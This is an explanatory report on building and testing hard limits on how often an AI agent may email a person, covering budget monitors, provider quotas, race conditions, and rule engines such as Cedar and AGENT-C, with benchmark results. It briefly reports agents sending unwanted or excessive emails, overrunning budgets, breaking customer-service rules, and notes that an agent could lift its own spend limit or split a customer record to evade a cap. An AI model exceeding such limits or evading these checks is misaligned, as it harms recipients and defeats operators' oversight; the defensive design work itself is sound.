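The choice between a gateway and the mail provider depends on which routes the shop needs to cover. If the shop's order system and its agent send from the same email account, the provider can count both, while a gateway that handles only the agent's calls would miss the order system's messages. If the agent can also send text messages, a gateway can count them together with the emails, which the mail provider can't do. The shop could also send everything, including the order system's messages, through one gateway.

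Baracaldo recommends an older arrangement from access control that makes this kind of change easier. One component intercepts the action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third stores the rules. The shop could then add a new channel by putting another interception point in front of it, without duplicating the daily limit.

### Counting before the message leaves

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) shows how a check can be in the right place and still run too late. Its goal is to stop agents from using unlimited resources, and it opens with a reported case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000.

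Their remedy is a formal contract for each agent, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ). The letters stand, in order, for the input, the output, the skills the agent may use, its resource budgets, its time limit, the conditions for success and the conditions that end the run. If b<sub>i</sub> is the budget for resource i, and c<sub>i</sub>(t) is the amount used by time t, the agent must keep c<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ b<sub>i</sub> for every resource.

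Ye and Tan enforce the budgets in two ways. Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget in the agent's prompt and relies on the agent to economise. Ye and Tan note that models often overrun tight budgets they know only from a prompt. Hard enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because a separate monitor adds up what the agent has used after each action and halts the agent if it has broken a limit.

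The main resource is tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for their models. The monitor counts them after each call because nobody knows how many a call will use until it has finished. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. That overrun is tolerable for a budget, because the operator pays for 16,000 extra tokens but avoids paying for many more.

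The same procedure doesn't work for a limit of one email a day. When the agent sends Berg a second email, the monitor raises her count to two and halts the agent, but only after she has received the email.

The software can check the limit before an email goes out, because the email's effect on the count is known in advance. If Berg has received n messages today and the limit is L, the software passes on the shop's next message only if n + 1 ≤ L. With n = 1 and L = 1, it blocks the message. Nylas does something similar with its own quotas, reserving a place before each send and giving it back if the send fails.

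A limit per person needs software that can refuse one message and let the agent carry on with the rest. Halting the agent as soon as it reaches the limit would not fix the later count. Ye and Tan's formal rule ends a run this way, when usage equals the budget, so the first email to Berg would stop the agent from writing to any other customer. A single tool call may also address dozens of people, some of whom have already had their message for the day. And since a contract covers one agent on one task, the afternoon's run would start with a new count.

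Ye and Tan's experiments are weaker evidence for hard enforcement than they appear. In the largest, agents wrote and revised code for 70 programming problems. Contracts cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461, while the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. But the agents with contracts also had their budgets in their prompts. They could make at most three rounds of revisions, instead of the others' six, and their contracts allowed only six calls to the model. The cap of 50,000 tokens can't have contributed, because a single run that reached it would have produced about three times the reported variance. The experiment doesn't show whether the savings came from the prompts, the limit on rounds, the limit on calls, or some combination of them.

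Counting emails afterwards is still useful. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss systems that reliably record a breach instead of preventing it. In their example, an army that knows its plan has been stolen can make a new one, so the stolen copy becomes worthless. The shop can't cancel the effect of a second email that way, but a record of it helps the shop find the fault and prevent a third.

### When the same counter only warns

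Some products let the operator choose whether a limit binds at all. Sluice's *Rate Limiting* describes a filter for email that agents send. By default it allows 100 emails an hour in total, 50 an hour to any one company's domain, and 10 a day to any one address. When the agent exceeds a limit, the filter does one of three things, depending on a setting:

- "Block" rejects the email with an error, and the agent can try again later.
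- "Queue" accepts the email but holds it for review.
- "Alert and continue" logs a warning and sends the email anyway.

Every setting counts the same way, but only the first two are hard constraints. The third only logs warnings, so the agent can keep sending without limit. Even with "block", the default limit would let Berg receive ten emails in a day, so the operator has to check the limit as well as the setting.

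OpenAI makes a similar distinction for customers who pay to use its models. According to its *Spend limits*, a spend alert sends a notification when monthly costs reach a chosen amount, but requests continue to work. If the customer sets a spend limit and turns on "Enforce a hard limit", requests fail after costs reach that limit. *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* adds that anyone with the right permissions can raise or remove the limit. An agent working through an administrator's account could therefore lift its own limit.

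Even the hard limit allows a slight overshoot, since the total takes time to update. This hardly matters on a budget of thousands of dollars, but when the limit is one message, one extra message doubles what the recipient gets.

Some customers have mistaken spending alerts for limits that stop requests. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer with dozens of projects reported that their budgets no longer stopped requests, although the documentation still called them hard limits. When the customer exceeded a $1 budget on a test project, a warning email arrived but requests kept working. The customer said OpenAI's support staff then confirmed that project limits had become notifications only. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, another user asked whether the old limit, which still appeared on a progress bar, had any effect.

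OpenAI now offers hard limits for projects, but a company can evidently change what a limit does without changing the number on the screen. The shop can adapt the one-dollar test to email by setting the limit to one message, trying to send two to its own address, and checking how many arrive. It should repeat the test after any change to the service.

Changing price plans can remove a limit, just as changing a setting can. On Nylas's free plan, an account can send 200 emails a day and the whole organisation can send 3,000 a month, and Nylas refuses any more. Its Full Platform plan has no daily cap per account. The plan includes 10,000 emails a month, after which Nylas keeps sending and charges for the extra. An operator who upgrades and wants to keep a daily maximum has to set one.

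### What mail providers limit by themselves

Mail providers also impose limits that an operator hasn't asked for. These form the outermost layer, and the agent can't change them. But providers design them to protect their own systems and their reputation with other mail services, so the limits are poorly suited to an individual recipient's needs.

A cap on the number of different recipients limits how many people an agent can reach but not how often it can contact each of them. Google, for example, lets a user of its paid Workspace service email up to 3,000 different addresses a day, of which up to 2,000 can be outside the organisation. Five emails to the same address count once toward these limits.

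Cloudflare's *Limits* gives no fixed daily sending quota. New accounts start with a low quota, which Cloudflare may raise automatically as the sender's reputation improves. This is sensible for controlling spam, but an operator who relies on the quota as a safety limit may have it raised without choosing to. Cloudflare also allows up to 50 recipients on each email.

Providers respond to complaints and failed deliveries as well as volume. For each agent account, Nylas tracks the bounce rate, which is the share of recent messages sent to addresses that don't exist, and the complaint rate, which is the share that recipients marked as spam or moved to their junk folder.

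| Nylas's response | Bounce rate | Complaint rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts the account under review, while sending continues | 5% | 0.1% |
| Pauses sending until staff clear it | 10% | 0.5% |

Email providers also enforce rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to avoid unwanted email and make it easy to unsubscribe, among other things. In November 2025, Google began stepping up enforcement by rejecting messages that don't comply, in some cases permanently. According to *How does Google Postmaster compliance work*, a page from Suped, which sells email monitoring, Google's limit for spam complaints is 0.3%, but delivery suffers above 0.1%. Those rates equal 15 and 5 complaints per 5,000 messages.

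Google also requires marketing and subscription messages to include a one-click way to unsubscribe. This is one of the few controls recipients have, though it works only if the sender's software acts on the request.

Complaint thresholds can't prevent the first unwanted messages, because they take effect only after recipients complain. If Nylas calculated the rate over 5,000 recent messages, it would take 25 complaints to pause the account. Many annoyed recipients just delete the message, so the number of people bothered could be much larger.

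The 300 or so emails from the AI Village's Claude agents were far too few to reach a cap of thousands a day, but a bounce threshold like Nylas's would probably have stopped that campaign early, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. None of these limits would have caught the thank-you email to Rob Pike. His address was real, the agent wrote to him only once, and he complained in public, while a complaint rate counts only what people do with the message in their mailbox.

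## The limit of one message per person per day, step by step

Some companies limit how many messages each recipient gets, whereas mail providers limit how many each account sends. Hello Retail, a Danish company, sells programs called Product Agents to online shops. The programs write to customers when, for example, a price drops. According to Hello Retail's *Message Scheduling and Prioritisation*, each recipient gets at most one of these messages a day across all channels. Shops can't turn this limit off, so it applies to them as well as to the agents.

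A shop can add stricter limits of its own. Each caps the number of messages sent through one channel over a rolling number of days, such as three emails in 30 days. A shop might want these limits because, as Hello Retail's *Set per-channel frequency limits for Product Agents* (2026) explains, several Product Agents may be running at once, for price drops, replenishment reminders, add-ons and alternative products, and the same shopper can qualify for a message from each. The daily limit always applies as well, so a custom limit can only tighten it.

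When several agents want to write to the same person at about the same time, the software compares their messages by relevance and priority, picks one, and postpones or skips the others. If a limit blocks a message, the software moves it to the next day and keeps trying daily until a slot is free or the message is no longer relevant.

The limit covers only Product Agent messages, so the shop can still send the same person a newsletter some other way that day. Hello Retail describes the Product Agents as a series of automatic checks and doesn't mention a language model, so they may be simpler than the agent that writes to Berg. No AI laboratory appears to have published a similar limit for its own agents.

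To build such a limit for its own agent, Berg's shop would first have to decide what "one", "message", "person" and "day" mean. Each word has at least two reasonable meanings, and products on the market differ in how they define all four.

### What counts as one message

Braze sells software for messaging customers. Its *Rate limiting and frequency capping* explains that Braze counts each time a campaign is sent to someone, no matter how many messages that person gets. If a campaign reaches Berg by email, on her iPhone and on her Android tablet, it counts once toward a limit that covers all channels. She could therefore get three messages in a day under a limit of one.

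The shop would do better to count each email or text message once per recipient, so that a tool call naming twelve recipients needs twelve slots. The simplest solution is an email tool that accepts only one recipient per call.

If the mail provider rejects a message, it shouldn't count toward the limit, because Berg never sees it. Braze's *Frequently asked questions* describes a similar rule for webhooks (automatic messages from one program to another), which count only after they are delivered. The shop may also want to exempt some messages, such as receipts.

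### Who counts as one person

Meiro's *Emails*, a guide to another marketing product, warns that the product's frequency cap applies to email addresses, not customer profiles. If Berg has given the shop her home, work and old university email addresses, a cap of one message per address per day lets her receive three a day.

To count people instead, the shop needs a table that links every address and phone number to a customer. The software looks up the customer before it checks the limit. It should also remove stray spaces and convert addresses to lower case, so that two spellings of the same address don't count as two people.

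Mistakes in the table can make the limit too loose or too strict. If Berg has two customer records, she can get two messages a day. If a couple share one record, a message to one of them prevents the other from getting one that day. When staff merge two records, they need to keep the sending history of both, or Berg may get another message that day.

The agent mustn't be able to change this table. Otherwise it could create a second record for Berg and email her again. It could do this without meaning to get around the limit, for example if it had a good reason to split her record while tidying the customer database.

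### When a day ends

Braze counts calendar days in the recipient's own time zone. Bloomreach's *Frequency policy* describes a rolling day instead, in which the software looks back 24 hours from the moment of sending. Under a limit of one message a day, the two methods treat some pairs of messages to Berg differently:

| Times of the two messages | Calendar day | Rolling 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
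| Monday 23:59 and Tuesday 00:01 | Both pass | Second fails |
| Monday 00:01 and Monday 23:59 | Second fails | Second fails |
| Monday 09:00:05 and Tuesday 09:00:02 | Both pass | Second fails |

More generally, a calendar limit of L messages a day allows up to 2L within a few minutes around midnight. Over a month the two methods allow about the same total, but the rolling day spaces the messages out.

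A calendar limit also depends on which time zone the software uses. If the shop's server uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the day changes at 4 p.m. in winter for a customer in California, so the limit would allow messages to her at both 3:59 and 4:01 p.m. A rolling day avoids this problem because it only measures the time between messages.

But rolling days can block a regular daily message, as the last row of the table shows. Customer.io's *Set up message frequency limits* explains that its software compares sending times down to the second, while processing time varies. Tuesday's reminder may therefore be blocked for being three seconds early. If the software retries until the message passes, the reminder can only get later from day to day. The shop could avoid this with a 23-hour window.

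Rolling days can also confuse operators. In the Customer.io forum thread *messaging limits on a rolling basis or by calendar*, a user with a limit of two messages a day asked why the software had blocked a Wednesday email to someone who had received one on Tuesday.

CrossEngage's *Frequency Capping* starts a 24-hour window when the first message goes out. For a limit of one, this gives the same result as looking back 24 hours from each new message. But with a limit of two, it could allow messages at 9:00 on Monday and 8:59 on Tuesday, then start a new window and allow two more at 9:01 and 9:02. Berg would get three messages within three minutes.

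Suppose the shop chooses calendar days, which are simpler to program. Its rule is now that it sends each customer at most one message, by email or text, on any date in the customer's time zone, whichever address, number or program it uses.

### Reserving the day's slot

The shop keeps its send record in a database, with one row for each customer and date on which it sends a message. It sets a rule in the database that no two rows may have the same customer and date. The database then rejects a second row for Berg on 6 October, whichever program tries to add it.

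Before sending anything, the software tries to add a row. If it succeeds, it has reserved Berg's slot for that day.

```
send_limited(address, text, task):
    person = look_up_person(address)
    day    = current date in the person's time zone

    add row (person, day, task, text, status "reserved")
        if a row for (person, day) exists: refuse, "already contacted today"
        if the database does not answer:   refuse, "cannot check the limit"

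    change status from "reserved" to "sending"
        if the row is over 60 seconds old or the day has ended:
            delete the row and stop

    result = mail_provider.send(address, text, key = task)

    if the provider accepts the message: set status to "sent"
    if the provider rejects the message: delete the row
    if the provider does not answer:     set status to "unknown"
```

The task is a label for the reason for the message, such as "delay notice, parcel 4471". It should come from the shop's order system, because an agent might label the same reason differently each time.

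At 9 a.m., the agent calls this function to email Berg an apology for her late parcel. The function adds the row and the mail provider accepts the email. At 3 p.m., another run of the agent tries to send her a discount code. The database already has a row for Berg on that date, so the function rejects the call without contacting the mail provider. The function has no input for the agent's reasons, so the agent can't change the result by explaining them.

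Refusing to send when the database doesn't answer makes the limit fail closed. An operator can't assume that a product fails closed by default. Zuplo's *Budgets and Costs* describes limits on what applications spend on AI models. Unless the operator changes a setting, requests go through when the counting service is unavailable, even from an application that is already over budget.

The reservation has to come before the action, and a system's description isn't always reliable about whether it does. In *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?*, Bartak (2026) reports tests of a one-cent budget at Orbyt Labs. The limit stopped the runs only after estimated usage had reached about 48 cents in one case and 40 in another. These figures were estimates of usage under a subscription, not bills. The company's written protocol called the mechanism a reservation, but Bartak concludes from the records that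 it stopped the runs after they had crossed the limit.

Budgets can use real reservations too. runcycles, a protocol for agent budgets, has software reserve an amount before an action and settle it afterwards.

### When two programs check at once

A simpler program might read the number of messages Berg has received today, send the email if the number is zero, and then update the record. This works until two running copies of the shop's software, called workers, deal with Berg at the same moment.

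| Step | Worker with the apology | Worker with the discount code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads the record: 0 messages today | |
| 2 | | Reads the record: 0 messages today |
| 3 | Sends its email | |
| 4 | | Sends its email |
| 5 | Updates the record | |
| 6 | | Updates the record |

Both workers follow the rule, yet Berg gets two emails because each worker leaves a gap between reading the record and updating it. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which program gets to each step first.

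Braze describes a message cap in its own product as inexact and gives an example. A game shows a message to players who finish a level, with a cap of 100 showings, and the message has already been shown 99 times. Alice and Bob open the game, and Braze tells both their phones that they may show the message. Alice finishes the level and sees it, which brings the total to 100. Bob's phone hasn't contacted Braze since he opened the game, so he sees the message too when he finishes the level, and the total reaches 101.

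Many requests at once can also briefly exceed Cloudflare's spend limits for AI models, for the same reason.

Locking individual messages doesn't necessarily stop machines from exceeding a limit on the total. HeyCMO's *Cold Email* describes a system that sends up to 25 sales emails a day from a customer's own account. Several machines share the work, and each one locks the emails it picks up so that no other machine sends them. But the check on the daily limit counts only emails already marked "sent". If the count is 24 and two machines are each about to send a different email, both can pass the check, and the account sends 26.

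In the shop's version, both workers skip the reading step and try to add a row for Berg. The database accepts one row and rejects the other, even if the requests arrive in the same millisecond. The worker whose row was rejected never contacts the mail provider.

A counter can do the same job if the software increases it before sending. Courier's *Send Limits* describes a service that adds one to a counter for each message, then refuses the message if the new total is over the limit. If adding to the counter and reading the result are a single step, one worker gets 1 and the other gets 2, so only one email goes out. To allow three messages a day using rows, the shop can number the slots from one to three and forbid two rows with the same customer, date and slot number.

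Ordinary testing rarely reveals a race, because the gap may last only a few thousandths of a second. The shop can provoke one by starting 50 workers at once and having each try to email the same test address. Exactly one email should arrive. The shop should repeat the test many times, since a faulty program can pass once by luck.

### Using a rolling window instead

The unique row works because every message on 6 October has the same date. A rolling window has no such label, since it starts at a different moment for each message. The shop can instead keep one row per customer with the time of the latest reservation, and change it with a single conditional command:

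```
update latest_message
set    time = now
where  person = Berg
and    time <= now - 24 hours
```

If the command changes Berg's row, the software may send the email. If it changes nothing, she has had a message within the past 24 hours and the software refuses to send the email. When two workers run the command at the same time, the database makes one wait for the other. When the waiting worker's command runs, Berg's row already contains the new time, so the command changes nothing.

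A customer who has never been sent a message has no row yet, so the software has to add one. The database allows only one row per customer, so if two processes try to add it at the same time, only one succeeds. If the provider rejects the email, the software restores the earlier time. If the limit is above one, the software has to lock the customer's row, count the reservations from the past 24 hours, add another if the count is below the limit, and release the lock.

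The database should supply the current time. If each worker uses its own clock, a worker whose clock is ten minutes fast will send messages ten minutes too early. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires workers to use the database's time. It is a single-author draft that proposes how several programs can safely share one agent's budget.

Schrock also gives each reservation a deadline for starting the action, which the shop's calendar-day version needs too. Suppose a worker reserves Berg's Monday slot at 23:59, stalls, and sends the email at 00:03 on Tuesday. Her Tuesday slot is still free, so she could get a second email that day. The shop's function therefore checks the age of the row and the date again just before sending.

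Braze has a comparable problem with quiet hours, when it holds messages back overnight. If it delays an email from 11 pm until 8 am, it checks the frequency cap again in the morning and counts the email toward the new day.

None of this controls when an email arrives. If Berg's own mail service delays Monday's message until Tuesday, she may still receive two that day.

### When nobody knows whether a message went out

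When the mail provider doesn't answer, the request may have been lost, or only the confirmation. The shop's software can't detect which, but it has to either resend the request or stop.

If 50 of 5,000 requests get no answer, the provider may still have sent the email in, say, 30 of those cases. Retrying all 50 would then send 30 customers the message twice, and retrying none would leave 20 customers without it. Reserving a slot doesn't remove this choice, because the mail provider and the shop's database are separate systems and can't update their records in one step.

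Schrock's draft treats an unknown result as if the action had happened, so it still counts against the budget. He argues that losing some permitted actions is safer than letting one permission cover two. The shop's function likewise keeps the row when it sets the status to "unknown", so Berg can't get another message that day. This protects her from a duplicate, but she may not find out that her parcel is late. The shop can often find out later whether the email was sent by checking its Sent folder.

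The software can make many retries safe by attaching an idempotency key, a label that lets the provider recognise a repeated request. Nylas stores its response to each key for an hour. If the shop repeats the request with the same key within the hour, Nylas returns the original response without sending the email again. The shop can therefore retry automatically for up to an hour, as long as Berg's day hasn't ended. After that, a repeat may count as a new request, so the software should stop and leave the status as "unknown".

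For a retry, the software must also reuse the existing row, which it finds by looking for the same task and the status "unknown". If it tried to reserve a new slot, Berg's row would block the reservation.

Because the agent uses a language model, it may word the email differently when it tries again. If the shop attaches the old key to the new text, Nylas returns an error. If it attaches a new key, Berg may get two differently worded apologies for the same late parcel. The row therefore contains the text, so the software can resend exactly what the agent wrote the first time without asking it again.

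The key has to stay the same across attempts, and two of Nylas's guides handle this differently. In one, the sample function creates a random key each time the agent calls it and makes only one attempt per call. An agent that sees an error and calls the function again gets a new key, so the recipient may get a duplicate, yet the guide says that adding a key prevents duplicates from retried calls. The better design, in Nylas's guide to sending without human review, calculates the key from the incoming message and the type of action, so every attempt to answer the same message has the same key. This also helps when Nylas notifies the agent twice about one incoming email, which the guide warns can happen.

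An idempotency key stops the provider from sending the same email twice, but it doesn't replace a frequency cap. The apology and the discount code have different keys, so both would go out.

Crashes create the same uncertainty. A worker might stop after reserving the slot but before contacting the provider, or just after the provider has sent the email. The shop's function changes the status to "sending" immediately before it makes the request, so a row still marked "reserved" shows that no request was made. A clean-up program can delete that row once its 60 seconds have passed. A row marked "sending" has to stay, because the email may have gone out. Schrock's draft makes the same distinction.

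HeyCMO also marks emails as "sending", but according to its documentation, another worker can pick up such an email after a crash. If the crash came after the email had left, the recipient would get it twice, although the documentation also includes a guarantee that running the process again can never send a duplicate. The database query in the documentation selects only emails with the status "queued", so an email marked "sending" would stay stuck instead. The shop should test this case by deliberately stopping a worker at each step.

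### One record for every agent

If four agents each keep their own count, each can send Berg one message a day without breaking its limit, so she could get four. In general, k separate counts with a limit of L each allow up to k × L messages.

Schrock's draft requires every program that uses the same budget to reserve from the same store. Copying the counts between agents every few minutes isn't enough, because the agents can all message the same person before the next copy. An operator that can't arrange a shared store may claim only a limit for each program, not a limit on the total.

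Nylas's sample code, which keeps its counters in the program's memory, is further from a limit per person. Each counter belongs to a mailbox, so all 50 of the messages it allows in an hour could go to Berg. In the guide to sending without review, the function checks the limit, sends the email and only then adds it to the count. If the request times out, the function stops before updating the count, so the email isn't counted even if it was sent.

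Nylas designed these counters to stop a runaway program, which they can do reasonably well. A shop that also wants to protect Berg needs a lasting count of the messages sent to her.

Some marketing products share message counts among only some campaigns. In Bloomreach, campaigns under the same frequency policy share a limit, but campaigns under different policies don't affect each other. An operator who creates a separate policy for each agent therefore gives each agent a separate allowance.

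Customer.io's *Message frequency limits* describes campaigns that share one count of the messages a customer receives but have different limits. In its example, a customer named Sid is in one campaign with a limit of two emails a week and another with a limit of five. Each campaign sends him an email on Monday. The stricter campaign can't send another on Tuesday, because Sid has already had two emails that week, but the other campaign can still email him on Wednesday. Customer.io applies no limit to a workflow until the operator assigns one.

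*The 5 AI Agent Governance Rules Nobody Talks About* (Grove, 2026), from the newsletter *The $200/Month CEO*, describes what can happen when agents don't share a record. A startup says it runs on ten AI agents. Its agents emailed one person three times in five days, and the person told them to stop. Then a different agent, working from the same contact list, emailed that person again. In another case, someone asked to be removed, but the startup removed them from only one agent's list, so they got another email.

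The evidence for this is weak. The newsletter reports on its own business and advertises a $19 toolkit for running agents. According to its header, Grove is an AI agent and no person reviewed the text before publication. *Week 13* (Grove, 2026), published the same day with the same notice, reports that the agents sent more than 5,000 emails in 90 days and got about ten replies from people. Nobody outside the startup appears to have checked either account.

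If the story is accurate, a limit of one message a day might not have helped, even with a shared record. Three emails in five days can all fall on different days, and so can the one that came after the request to stop. The shop therefore also needs a permanent list of people who don't want to hear from it. The sending function should check that list before it reserves a slot, so that once Berg tells one agent to stop, no agent can write to her.

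Grove's remedy includes such a list and a gap of at least seven days between emails to the same person. The startup stores the time of each person's last email in a shared file, and every agent checks it before sending. That check would have caught the emails in the story. But if the agents themselves have to remember to check the file, the rule is still a written policy. Two agents could also read the file at the same time and both send, as the workers did with the apology and the discount code.

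### What happens to a refused message

The shop's function gives the day's slot to the first message the agent tries to send. Braze does the same when several messages could take the last place under a cap. If the agent sends Berg a discount code at nine, it can't tell her about a late parcel at three. Hello Retail's comparison of priorities helps when both messages are waiting, but at nine the shop may not know about the delay. The shop could hold promotional messages until the evening, which would leave the slot free for most of the day.

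The shop also has to decide what to do with the message that didn't go out. OneSignal, which sends push notifications, drops any that go over its cap. Customer.io marks a blocked message as undeliverable unless the operator has set a retry period of up to 48 hours. Customer.io recommends a retry period at least as long as the period the limit covers. With a limit of one email every 24 hours, a message blocked two hours after the last one has to wait another 22 hours, so it will never go out if the software retries for only 12 hours.

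Retrying for longer can create a queue. If the shop's agents produce two messages a day for Berg and the limit allows one, ten messages are waiting after ten days. Some will also be out of date. An email about a parcel arriving "tomorrow" is wrong if it goes out a day late. Hello Retail stops retrying when a message is no longer relevant. Customer.io can keep retrying even after the customer has left the automated sequence that the message came from.

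The shop doesn't need to save the text of a message that the limit blocks, because its agent can easily write a new one. The shop can keep the task and tell the agent when it can next message Berg. The next day, the agent can check where the parcel is and write to her only if she still needs to know.

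## Rule engines that check an agent's actions

The shop's sending function enforces a single rule, which a programmer wrote into its code. An operator with dozens of tools and rules can instead use a rule engine, a program that checks each tool call against a list of formal rules and blocks any call that breaks one. Vendors often call this a policy engine. It lets the operator change a rule without rewriting the tools.

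### What a program can enforce by watching

No rule engine can enforce every rule, however well its programmers build it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out where the limit lies. He considered programs that watch another program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule, a group that includes Anderson's reference monitor. Such a monitor can't see what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only under three conditions:

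- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, not on a comparison with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. For example, under the rule "Never send Berg a second message today," the bad thing is the second message, which the monitor can block just before the agent sends it.

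A liveness property means that some good thing eventually happens, such as "every customer eventually gets a reply". If Berg writes on Monday and has heard nothing by Friday, the agent could still reply on Saturday or any later day. The monitor can therefore never establish that the agent has broken the rule, and stopping the agent would only make a reply less likely.

Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. After a customer pays for a service, a monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver it. But the program can still do nothing, and the monitor can't force it to deliver.

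"Reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment. A monitor still can't enforce it, since halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a deadline measured in the program's own steps. That wouldn't help Berg much, because the monitor could enforce "reply within ten steps" by halting the agent after nine, which would leave her without a reply.

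The first condition excludes some rules about secrets. Whether an email reveals Berg's income may depend on what the agent would have written if her income had been different, but the monitor checks only the email the agent actually wrote.

Schneider's monitors end the whole run, but the shop wants to refuse one message and let the agent carry on. He found that giving monitors this option doesn't change which rules they can enforce. To make sure customers get replies, the shop needs software that acts by itself, for example by sending a standard answer to anyone who has waited 20 hours.

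### How much a rule has to remember

Basin et al. (2012) note that rules about access based on past actions are among those a monitor can enforce. But the monitor has to remember the relevant part of the past, and rules differ in how much they need. Here is one rule that needs no memory, one that needs a count and one that needs the order of events:

```
No memory:
    refuse send_email(to)  if the address ends in "@example.org"

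A count:
    refuse send_email(to)  if this person has had a message today

An order of events:
    refuse send_email(to)  if this person has not yet given consent
```

The engine needs only the call itself to check the first rule. For the second, it needs a count for each customer and day, which is always zero or one because the limit is one. For the third, it needs a record of whether each customer has consented, updated when consent arrives.

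Schneider represents rules as automata, which are sets of states with permitted moves between them. His example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state where the program may send. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which has no move for sending. The shop could enforce "no messages after Berg opts out" in the same way.

Many engines have no memory of their own. Cedar, an open-source rule language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is widely used in this field, and AWS describes standard Cedar policies as stateless, meaning they evaluate only the current request. Suppose the shop's agent tries to email Berg at nine and again at three. The two requests can be identical except for the time, which doesn't show whether the first email was sent. A stateless engine that allows the first request therefore has no basis for refusing the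 second.

The same problem affects limits on sums of money. In an example from AWS, a Cedar rule lets an agent make refunds of less than $500. An agent could make ten refunds of $499 without breaking the rule.

Other software can supply what the engine doesn't remember. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes a system that adds facts about recent events to each request before Cedar checks it. One of its rules stops an agent from changing a record if a person changed it in the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The shop could supply Berg's message count in the same way:

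```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.messages_today >= 1 };
```

This rule is only as reliable as the software that fills in `messages_today`, which has to take the number from the send record and not from the agent. Cedar only compares the number with the limit, so the shop still has to reserve the day's slot before it sends a message.

### Amazon's rules with a memory

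AWS sells a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service's full release in March, with rules written in Cedar. AWS later added a new language, Dogwood, in which operators write rules about past actions. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, Dogwood supports rate limits, time windows and required earlier steps. It can therefore count past calls without a separate system.

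According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can check only the history of one "policy session". If the shop starts a new session for the afternoon's run, the rule won't count the morning's email to Berg. To enforce a daily limit, the shop would have to keep all its runs in one session or again supply the count from its send record.

InfoQ (2026) reports several drawbacks of adding memory. The engine has to track events, and checks can take longer as the event log grows. Cedar's tools can analyse a set of rules mathematically before the rules take effect, but they don't work on rules about past events, which is why AWS built a separate language. Agents also make several calls at once, and a rule that works when calls arrive one by one can fail when they overlap, so the shop should test for race conditions here too.

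The Dogwood specification and a program that applies it are public, but *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that the program is for reference, not for production use.

### AGENT-C

Researchers have measured how well some of these engines work. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present AGENT-C, which checks rules about the order of actions while the model is still writing its tool call. An operator builds rules from five basic forms:

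| Form | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | At least one call to a tool meets a condition |
| Before | Before calling one tool, the agent must have called another |
| After | After calling one tool, the agent must later call another |
| Seq | The run contains a call to one tool and then a call to another |

The operator can combine these with "and", "or" and "not". Conditions can refer to a call's inputs and to the results of earlier calls. A further construct, `state()`, looks up facts in the tools' own data, such as which card paid for an order. In this language, "no message before consent" would be:

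```
Before(send_email(to = a), True,
       record_consent(address = b), a == b)
```

`True` means that the rule covers every address, and the last part requires that the consent came from the same one.

When the model starts to write a tool call, AGENT-C proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes the name of the tool and then its inputs, one at a time. If an input is of the wrong type, such as text where the tool needs a number, AGENT-C deletes it and has the model write it again.
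2. Once the call is complete, AGENT-C looks up any facts that the rules need.
3. It adds the call to the history of the run and translates the history and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A program called Z3 works out whether the run could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules.
5. If it could, the tool runs. If not, AGENT-C deletes the call and the model tries again. After a set number of failures, the model gets an error message instead.

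Each Z3 check has a two-minute limit. AGENT-C accepts a call only after a positive result, so a check that times out should lead to a refusal.

Step 4 checks possible continuations because of After rules. If an agent has to close every file it opens, it hasn't broken the rule just by opening one. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, AGENT-C records that the run ended in error. But it can't make the model close the file, which is the limit Schneider identified.

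AGENT-C can delete part of a call only if it has the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet don't provide all of these, so with those models AGENT-C checks each call once it is complete and has the model write another if the call breaks a rule. Both methods block every forbidden call, but in a test with the small open model Qwen3-8B, rewriting whole calls reduced completed retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5% and increased the text the model had to produce by two-thirds.

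The main tests used τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service tasks. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, with another model playing the customer. The shop's rules include confirming who a customer is before doing anything else, and paying refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Kamath and colleagues compared AGENT-C with an agent that had no outside checks and with two other systems. DynaGuard uses a second model to judge each call against the written policy. AgentSpec is a rule engine whose rules have a trigger, conditions to test and a response. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the results were:

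| Check | Shop: kept the rules | Shop: completed | Airline: kept the rules | Airline: completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Without AGENT-C, stronger models followed the rules more often but still broke them in some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 had similar rates. With AGENT-C, both models followed the rules in 100% of the tasks and completed slightly more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the shop tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks.

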